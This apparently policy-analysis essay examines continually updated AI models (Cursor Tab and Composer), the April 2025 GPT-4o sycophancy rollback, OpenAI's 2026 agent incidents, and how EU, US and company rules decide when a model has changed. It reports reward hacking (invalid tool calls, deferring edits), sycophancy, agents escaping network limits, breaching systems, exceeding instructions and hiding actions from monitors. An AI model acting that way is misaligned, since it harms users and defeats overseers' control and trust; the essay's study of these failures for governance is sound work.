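A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance gets -0.15, so in the second case the model does better by showing nothing. The reward in the real product also depends on the suggestion's length and whether the model can go on to make others elsewhere in the code.

Cursor turns these rewards into training steps using the same kind of gradient as SEAL, one that weights each action by its reward. It can estimate this gradient from its own records of which suggestion it showed, how probable the model had made that suggestion, and whether the user accepted it. Rejected suggestions have a negative reward, so training makes them less likely, whereas SEAL's failed self-edits contributed nothing to the gradient.

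The estimate is valid only for actions taken by the model that Cursor is about to update. Each step changes the weights, so the data already collected describe an older version's behaviour. Cursor therefore releases the new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before taking the next step. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. At that rate, Cursor could complete 12 to 16 rounds in a day of uninterrupted work, with roughly 25 to 33 million requests arriving during each round.

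Cursor has to release each checkpoint of Tab to get data for the next training step, whereas stage-based limits assume that training ends before release. Ai2, by contrast, could have withheld Olmo 3 after the last training step and still had a finished model. A rule requiring approval before each release would apply to Tab a dozen times a day, which is a lot to ask of a reviewer. Approving the whole arrangement would take only one review, but would leave the same doubt as in the case of the chatbot retrained on a timer.

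Jain does not describe a test that a checkpoint must pass before it reaches users, or a person who approves it. Cursor may well have both, since a short post about a training method would probably leave them out.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. This is useful in an editor, but it is a narrow change in behaviour, and Cursor published the percentages without the underlying data.

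Cursor could have achieved something similar without changing its model. As Jain recounts, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a small separate model with 11 inputs to score suggestions and hid any that scored below 15%. A company using this design can adjust the filter as often as it likes without changing the main model's weights. GitHub later built its own model for predicting a programmer's next edit and improved it through several major updates, so a product of this kind evidently doesn't need new weights every two hours.

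The technique is also fairly easy to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version built on a coding assistant called Continue. The software records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds, so training treats a good suggestion as rejected if the programmer takes longer than that to read it.

### A coding agent trained on live use

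Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company was training it in a similar way. Each cycle takes about five hours and starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software turns the users' responses into rewards and calculates a change to all the weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, and deploys it if the results are good.

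So Composer does have a check before promotion, the step at which a changed version replaces the one users receive. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person or a script decides that the results are good enough. That would be the main question for the Beijing red line, which requires explicit human approval. Jackson and colleagues also don't mention any test of safety behaviour, although Shao and colleagues found that an agent could lose many of its refusals by learning from ordinary software work. If the evaluations compare each checkpoint only with the previous one, they may miss a slow decline. A loss of a fifth of a point per update is easy to overlook, but with an update every five hours, it adds up to nearly a point a day.

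Cursor measured the benefit by giving some users the updated version of Composer 1.5 and others the old one. With the update, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller effects are.

Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the call was invalid, so these never earned a negative reward. Cursor reports that the model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

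The second problem was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Asking is often the right thing to do, so no single conversation would have looked wrong. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling across many conversations, and stopped the decline by changing the reward. Since the training data come from live sessions, checkpoints with this habit had presumably reached users by then.

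Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated exercise, a model that exploits the scoring gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work doesn't get done. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then behaves differently. This is a good reason to train on real use, and a reason to worry about evaluations before promotion, which usually take place in artificial environments too.

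It is unclear how much live training contributed to Cursor's newer models. Cursor credits larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods for Composer 2.5. It built that model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so any tests Moonshot ran were on a version that Cursor's customers never use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users notice that a model is gaming their feedback only if they dislike the result. OpenAI had learned this a year earlier, when it trained a model partly on feedback from people who liked being flattered.

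On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

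OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May in a post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably made things worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

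Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests, had experts try the model by hand, and gave it to a small share of users for comparison. The evaluations looked good, and those users seemed to like the model, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

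Human approval failed here even though the people who gave it had a warning available. A saved copy of the earlier version and a few days of public complaints limited the harm. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also admitted it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

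The rollback began three days after the rollout ended. In that time, a company on Composer's five-hour cycle could have released 14 more checkpoints, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. The company could still restore an earlier checkpoint, but finding the last good one would take more work, and restoring it would discard anything useful the later ones had learned.

| System | Time between updates | What it learned from | Checks before promotion | Who approved |
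|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | None described | Not stated |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours at the fastest | Users' responses to the agent's work | Evaluations for regressions | Not stated |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Months (five major updates in its first year) | User ratings, among several other rewards | Evaluations, safety tests, expert trials, a trial with some users | OpenAI, which named no individual |

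### Rapid checkpoints and uninterrupted change

In all three systems, the developer collects data from many users, produces a new checkpoint and deploys it. The weights stay fixed between updates. An evaluator with access could test Composer's current checkpoint, and the results would apply to the model customers use until the next update. Training is still an identifiable event on the company's own servers. Of the four assumptions behind stage-based limits, Cursor's method mostly undermines the fourth, which is that the developer releases a model at a definite point and then stops working on it.

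*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) stated in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use as a human brain does. Wilf-Townsend knew that Tab was updated several times a day but did not count it as such a model. No frontier laboratory appears to have announced a product in 2026 that updates its weights in this way either. Their chatbots store what they remember about users in notes rather than in the weights.

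If such products do arrive, Wilf-Townsend expects at least as many models as users, because each copy would learn from its own owner, so there would be no common version to test or restore. Cursor is moving slightly in that direction. Jackson and colleagues say it is exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organisations, which live training makes easier because the data already come from people in those organisations.

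Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Cursor wrote about its method to promote a better product, and OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o because millions of people had seen it misbehave. An update that made a model slightly worse without anyone noticing would not lead to a blog post. The published cases therefore show that rapid updating is practical and that some failures can be reversed, but not how often updates go wrong.

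### Models that act on the outside world before release

OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 that it is no longer safe to assume a model can do little outside the company before release, the assumption that justifies a check at release.

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was working on a search task using a stored copy of the web. OpenAI believed the agent could not reach the live internet. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent guessed which public benchmark the task came from and looked for the answer in the benchmark's data. After that failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a chatbot run by another company, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In some of its questions, it asked how to get wider access to the web.

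The direct consequences seem to have been slight, but the response was slow. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Cursor takes less time than that to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next one.

OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this work, a structured argument that it was safe to proceed. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption failed for every activity that relied on the same network, so the company paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It also permanently abandoned the affected model, even though, according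 to Business Standard, the reward in that run had correctly penalised the behaviour.

The scope of that decision matters for stage-based limits because a rule covering only training would have left evaluation and internal use running with the same models, tools and gap. Evaluation was no safer in practice. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test for which the company had removed their usual safeguards. Writing in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called this the most severe event the company had seen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI's pause after that incident also applied to an activity rather than a stage of development. The company stopped its frontier models from running in research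 clusters where they could execute code.

Misconduct may also be connected to training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tools in unintended ways.

Accounts of the September pause differ in emphasis. An Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times says the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. In another, they found access keys for data at the Department of Education. The government said no private information had leaked from the first site and it had seen no damage to the second.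 OpenAI's own statement, quoted by Business Standard, is better evidence of why the company acted, and it gives the incident of 20 September as the reason for the pause.

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company puts the pause at 11 days, which means that it counts from the day of the incident. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models restarted at the same time.

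Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that was still connected to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. There is little outside confirmation of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October on vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

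OpenAI has kept its stages and added protections that apply across them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. Monitoring now covers every internal use involving tools. Frontier models are to have no live internet access during training.

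That last rule would be awkward for companies that train their models on real use, as Cursor does. Composer gets its training data by working on users' real projects, so it learns from contact with the outside world. Cursor could comply only by classing that work as deployment and the calculation of new weights as training, although both happen within the same five-hour cycle.

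## How laws and company frameworks decide that a model has changed

Labelling one half of Composer's five-hour cycle "deployment" and the other half "training" could have legal consequences. Laws in the EU, California and New York attach duties to a new model, a deployment or a modification, so each needs a test for when a model has changed enough to trigger those duties. Only the EU's law has a provision written for systems that keep learning.

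### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are the products companies build around models. Its strictest rules for systems apply to those it calls high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or serves as a medical device. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider does the check itself.

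The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes this as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The law then treats the result as a new system. If a customer or another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

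The definition concerns what a change does and does not mention weights or training, so it could also cover an agent that refuses far less often because of its saved notes. CERRE lists new tools, revised standing instructions, altered filters and changes to human oversight among the changes that could matter. The drawback is that somebody has to measure a change's effect before anyone knows whether the rule applies.

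Even ordinary updates can be hard to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds an analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. CERRE leaves two other cases open. In one, the personnel department only retrains the model periodically on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In the other, the department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview but doesn't change the model. CERRE asks for official criteria, with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

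CERRE, a research centre on European regulation, had support or input for this work from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how often reassessment is required. Its examples are still useful because they do not all support lighter rules. In one, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and the third uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor updates its model within a plan it declared in advance, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system's developers tested it with the old risk scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it.

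The high-risk duties will not apply until late 2027 or 2028. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, changes other definitions in the same article but not the definition of substantial modification. As of December 2026, therefore, no provider has had to defend its reading of the term under these rules.

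### Learning within limits set in advance

Article 43(4) of the Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter use. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE reads this as covering online learning from users' reactions, as long as the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

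For example, the provider of the recruitment tool might document that the model will retrain every month on new applications, stay above a stated level of accuracy, and wrongly reject men and women at rates no more than two percentage points apart. A retrained model that meets these conditions needs no new assessment. If the difference reached five points, the provider could no longer rely on the exception and would have to decide whether the change was substantial.

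Under the AI Act, a decision taken in advance can cover later changes to a high-risk system if it specifies them. This comes close to settling whether the engineer who set the retraining timer approved every later run. Medical device regulators have more experience with such approvals. Under the AI Act, however, the person who sets the limits and the person who judges whether they are adequate may both work for the provider.

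The amount of control this gives depends on how the provider sets the limits. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broader one means fewer reassessments later. A provider can set limits only on what it thinks to measure. OpenAI had several kinds of test for the GPT-4o update but none for sycophancy, so the flattering model would have stayed within limits based on those tests.

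Article 15 of the Act separately covers feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A recruitment tool could easily create such a loop. If it slightly favours applicants from one university, the retailer hires more of them, and next year's records of successful employees contain more of that university's graduates. When the model retrains on those records, they appear to support its bias.

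The duty covers only biased outputs. Composer's habit of asking questions to put off risky edits also grew out of learning from use, but it was not bias in the usual sense. The Digital Omnibus does not change Article 15, but it makes some feedback loops easier to detect. Its new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as information on ethnicity or health, under strict conditions and where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It does not require them to do so. For systems outside the high-risk category, the article specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs.

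### Update opacity

A change within the agreed limits can still mislead the people who use the system. Suppose a doctor has learned that a tool underestimates risk in elderly patients, so she mentally adds a little to its scores. The vendor then retrains the tool and corrects the error. If nobody tells her, she keeps adding to scores that are now right, and her decisions get worse even though the model is more accurate.

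*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) analyses this kind of problem. Update opacity, a term Hatherley introduced in earlier work, occurs when expert users cannot say why a model now gives output *y* for input *x* when a previous version gave a different output, *z*. It differs from the general difficulty of explaining neural networks, because a doctor may have a good explanation of today's answer and still not know what has changed since last month.

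The information a doctor needs about an update may not exist, because nobody kept the old version or recorded what the update did. It may be in a technical file that she can't consult during an emergency, or it may reach her in a form she can't use, such as a notice that the vendor has revised its cross-validation procedure. Hatherley also distinguishes a related kind of variation, in which two copies of the same system behave differently at different sites because they have learned from different data. A doctor who moves between two hospitals would then face the same problem even if neither copy had been updated that day.

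The AI Act does little about this. Its test for change determines when a provider must reassess a system, and many permissible updates do not require reassessment. Notifying users of every update would not help either, since they would soon stop reading the notices, which could number a dozen a day for Cursor Tab. If updates stopped altogether, a system would become less suitable as conditions changed.

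Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a graded system. The provider chooses the properties that matter for a system *A*, such as accuracy, robustness and effective human oversight, and a way to measure each. At time *t* these measurements form a list of numbers,

**m**<sup>*A*</sup>(*t*) = (*m*<sub>1</sub>(*t*), …, *m*<sub>*n*</sub>(*t*)).

A rule *L*<sup>*A*</sup> then sorts every possible list into one of a few levels, so the system's level at any time is

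*T*<sup>*A*</sup>(*t*) = *L*<sup>*A*</sup>(**m**<sup>*A*</sup>(*t*)).

In the simplest example, accuracy is the only property, and the boundaries between the three levels are 0.68 and 0.9. A system whose accuracy slips from 0.97 to 0.92 stays at the top level, while a fall to 0.89 moves it down and calls for a response. The levels change in steps by design, because if they followed accuracy smoothly, small fluctuations near a boundary could set off repeated reassessments.

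The fall from 0.97 to 0.92 does not alter the level, but errors would rise from 3 in 100 to 8 in 100, and a doctor might reasonably want to check more of the answers. For changes like this, Ferrario and Hatherley add separate thresholds for when to tell users, which can differ between a doctor and a hospital manager.

This approach sensibly separates the question of whether a system may stay in use from the question of whether its users need to be told about a change, which the law tends to combine. But it leaves the hardest part, choosing the measures and thresholds, to the provider, because Ferrario and Hatherley hold that no single method can set them correctly for every system. To catch slow drift, the provider should probably compare each checkpoint with the last version that users knew about, as well as the previous one.

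### General-purpose models: one model for life

The EU's high-risk rules use the conformity assessment as a baseline, which describes the system as it was when last checked. CERRE points out that the model behind a general chatbot has no such baseline because nobody has assessed it for one defined purpose. Separate duties under the AI Act have applied to these models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since August 2026.

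The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the EU AI Act to these models. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to significantly affect the EU market, public health or safety. Its provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

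The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run. Everything the provider later does to develop the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models", so the guidelines set no point at which continued development produces a new model. The Commission justifies this approach on the practical ground that developers merge, compress and retrain models in such tangled ways that it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins.

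On this view, Olmo 3.1 is still Olmo 3, and a chatbot that learned every night for ten years would remain the same model. Continual learning therefore could not exempt a model from the rules. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and, if the model poses systemic risk, must keep assessing and reducing that risk. The guidelines suggest combining continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

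If no update ever makes a new model, no update by itself requires a new decision. The provider chooses the intervals and identifies the key decisions. If a company releases a checkpoint every five hours, it is unclear whether each release counts as a key decision or only the original choice to work this way does.

The Act's rules for a model begin when the provider places it on the market. Research, testing and development before that point are exempt, except for testing in real-world conditions. CERRE describes how companies try unreleased models on public comparison sites, or send some of their existing users' requests to a new version. It isn't clear which of these practices count as research. When a company trains its models on customer interactions, the same session can be a test of one checkpoint, a source of training data for the next, and a paid service.

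The guidelines count a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This covers some uses of a model before release that other rules miss.

### The one-third test

The guidelines set a different rule for downstream modifiers, meaning actors other than the original provider who modify the model. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

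If *C*<sub>0</sub> is the original training computation and *C*<sub>mod</sub> is the computation for the modification, the test is

*C*<sub>mod</sub> > *C*<sub>0</sub>/3.

When the modifier does not know *C*<sub>0</sub> and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10<sup>25</sup> if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it does not.

The Commission made the test relative because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more computation than training a small one on the same text, so a fixed limit would have treated equivalent modifications differently. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion in 2025. If someone's modification does meet it, their documentation needs to cover only their own changes and data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model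 does too, and the modifier takes on the duties that come with that risk.

The test applies to companies such as Cursor, which built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, stresses that the test does not apply to the original provider. OpenAI could therefore use ten times the original computation to update its own model without coming under the test.

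The European Commission's texts differ on how firm the one-third figure is. Its guidelines call the figure an indicative criterion and put the effect of the change first. Its *General FAQ* says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" a modification uses more than a third of the original computation. A company that had greatly changed a model with little computation might prefer the FAQ. Neither text is binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

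It can also be hard to tell who is modifying the model. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's servers, the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. If so, a personal chatbot that learned from its owner on OpenAI's servers would remain OpenAI's model, but an owner who downloaded an open model and let it learn on a home computer would be the modifier.

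### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model, roughly what the EU calls general-purpose, whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies. The definition does not end the count at release, so a model could start below the threshold and become a frontier model through updates.

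The words "the developer applies" matter when a model learns during use. If Cursor computes new weights on its own servers from customers' sessions, Cursor clearly seems to be applying the modification. If a copy changes itself on a customer's computer, under rules that the developer built in, a lawyer could argue either side. The law also defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, with the necessary computing power. Like the red line and the Rome text, this definition depends on a person having begun the process. Someone who slightly modifies another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer.

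SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This excludes purely internal use, although large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The definition also excludes making a model available primarily so that others can help develop or evaluate it. A company could try to claim this exception for Tab, where each release to users provides the data for the next training step. The claim would probably fail while customers pay for the product and rely on it every day, since development is then hardly the primary purpose.

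SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its main duties do not yet bind anyone as of December 2026. The legislature's original 2025 version also set a minimum cost for the computation that went into a model. Amendments have since brought the act's central definitions largely into line with California's, including the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Where the definitions match, later training by the developer also counts in New York, and the meaning of "substantial modification" is no clearer than in California's law.

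### What company frameworks treat as a change

California defers to the companies' own frameworks, which gives them some legal weight. The frameworks' triggers for a new evaluation have become less numerical over time.

The late 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a fairly precise test for when a model had changed. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model that had been through one. That meant at least four times the effective computation, a measure that also accounts for better training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The time limit suited continual learning quite well, because even a model that changed only a little every day would eventually have needed an assessment. The rewritten policy of February 2026 relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic undertook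 to publish every three to six months.

Unlike a definition of change, a fixed schedule for reassessing models works even if nobody can say when a model became a different one. But it is slow compared with how quickly systems now in use are updated. At five hours per update, Composer could go through more than 400 checkpoints in three months.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, even if OpenAI only uses them internally. It also covers smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large capability gains, and changes in deployment conditions that make earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. One of its examples of such a change is allowing customers to fine-tune a model. The reviews between stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier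 AI risk* suit continual learning less well, because a model that is trained and used at the same time could move between stages several times a day.

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective computation and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version has no such numbers. It calls for a risk assessment before a model's first external deployment, and for another if a later version of the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

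None of these triggers specifically covers weights that change during use. Most can cover such changes if someone notices that the model has become more capable. But further learning can weaken safety while capability stays the same, as it did in the self-distillation of Qwen3. A trigger that depends on better performance would not have led anyone to test that model again. OpenAI's condition about earlier reports is broader, although it concerns the circumstances in which people use a model more than changes in the model itself.

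### An illustrative count of training computation

Since the laws set their thresholds as counts of operations, one can ask how quickly a model that learns in use would reach them. The example here does not describe an actual product.

For an ordinary language model, the European Commission's guidelines approximate training computation as

*C* ≈ 6*PD*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the network reads a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. The first phase of Olmo 3's pretraining, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, comes to about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, and for those the active weights are the ones to count.

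Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights and each copy learns from 10 million tokens a day. Then

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a day.

If the original model poses systemic risk and its training computation is unknown, the one-third test sets the limit at 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. One copy would need about 1,500 years to reach that limit, while a million copies, counted together, would reach it in about 13 hours.

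| Threshold | One copy | A million copies counted together |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test, original computation unknown (3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>) | 1,500 years | 13 hours |
| EU presumption of systemic risk (10<sup>25</sup>) | 4,600 years | 40 hours |
| California, and New York on the shared definition (10<sup>26</sup>) | 46,000 years | 17 days |

The table covers only learning during use, but the original training also counts toward the last two thresholds. A provider whose model had taken 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train would have 10<sup>24</sup> left before the EU presumption applied. A million copies would use that up in four hours. The Commission accepts estimates of training computation that are off by as much as 30%, so the provider might not know whether it had already passed the threshold.

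Which column applies depends on whether the learning of separate copies should be added together, and none of the texts directly addresses this. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the computation that trained those weights counts towards the merged model's total. A company that merged the weights of a million copies each night would therefore have to use the right-hand column.

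If the copies never share what they learn, the left-hand column seems the better reading. Under the guidelines, providers count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, and what one customer's copy learns doesn't contribute to another's. But the guidelines also treat all of a provider's later development as part of a single model, which could favour adding up the computation across copies. California's text has the same ambiguity. It counts the modifications that a developer applies to a preceding model, and small modifications to a million copies could be counted together or separately for each copy.

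There is also some doubt about whether learning after release counts in the EU at all. The guidelines tell providers to monitor their computation throughout the lifecycle and to include anything that directly contributes to updating the weights. But recital 111 of the AI Act, which the guidelines interpret, refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". The guidelines probably reflect how the Commission would act, but a provider who disagreed could point to the recital.

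A single shared model that learns from everyone avoids the problem of copies. If it has the same 100 billion active weights and the company trains it on 5 billion tokens every five hours, in line with the "billions" that Cursor reports for Composer, each cycle uses 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The company would pass 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations after about 1,100 cycles, or nearly eight months, although the update that took it past that total would be no more important than the others.

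### Changes that take almost no computation

A direct weight edit could change a model significantly while using far less computation than any of these limits. Once GPT-6 Astra had chosen its repair of the small Qwen model, calculating the new values for 131,072 weights took roughly half a million operations, which an ordinary phone can do in a fraction of a second. Astra also tested its edits by having the small model answer practice questions, but even 50 runs of 500 questions, with every answer at the maximum length, would take only about 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The lowest limit in the one-third test, a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, is more than 30,000 times higher.

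This leaves out Astra's own computation over more than 20 hours, and it is uncertain whether that should count. The guidelines exclude computation used purely for diagnosis, such as evaluations, and computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The second exclusion makes sense for research, because an engineer may learn something from a failed experiment that never becomes part of any model. But no human learned anything from Astra's trial runs before the edit was finished. Another model used what the runs showed and wrote the result into the weights. The runs would arguably count under the guidelines' general rule, which includes whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, but the Commission wrote that rule in 2025, before anyone had published such an edit.

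Limits based on effects cover direct edits better. A direct edit can be a substantial modification of a high-risk system under the AI Act, and a company that edits another's general-purpose model can become its provider if the model's capabilities change significantly. California's phrase "other material modifications" is also broad enough to include an edit, although the edit would add almost nothing to the compute count. To apply any of these rules, someone has to know that the edit took place and then measure its effects.

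## What medical-device regulation shows about approving change in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, can approve changes to diagnostic software before the company makes them. Someone outside the company therefore judges the limits on future changes. The AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance does not always require this outside review.

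### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The approach goes back to the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019. It defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input every time and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan could get one answer in March and another in June. AI devices on the market at the time were typically locked. A chatbot with frozen weights fits neither description well, because its output is usually partly random and it may answer the same question differently each time.

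The paper splits adaptation into learning and updating. Learning is working out how to behave differently, for instance from new cases in a training database. Updating is putting the new version into use, which is the same step as promotion. A regulator can therefore leave learning unrestricted and attach conditions to the update. This would be possible with Cursor's models but not with test-time training, where a model answers with its new weights immediately.

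The FDA sorted changes into those that affect a device's performance, its inputs or its intended use. Retraining a model to find more breast tumours changes its performance, and accepting scans from another manufacturer's machine changes its inputs. Both kinds of change seemed suitable for advance approval if the intended use stayed the same. The FDA was more cautious about changes in use, though it would consider some, such as adding a new group of patients. It would not let software for managing scar healing start diagnosing melanoma under its existing plan, because a mistake in diagnosis could be far more serious.

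The paper warned that the scheme might need new legal powers. Congress provided them for all devices in 2022, as Jessica Paulsen of the FDA explained in a presentation (Paulsen, *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, 2024).

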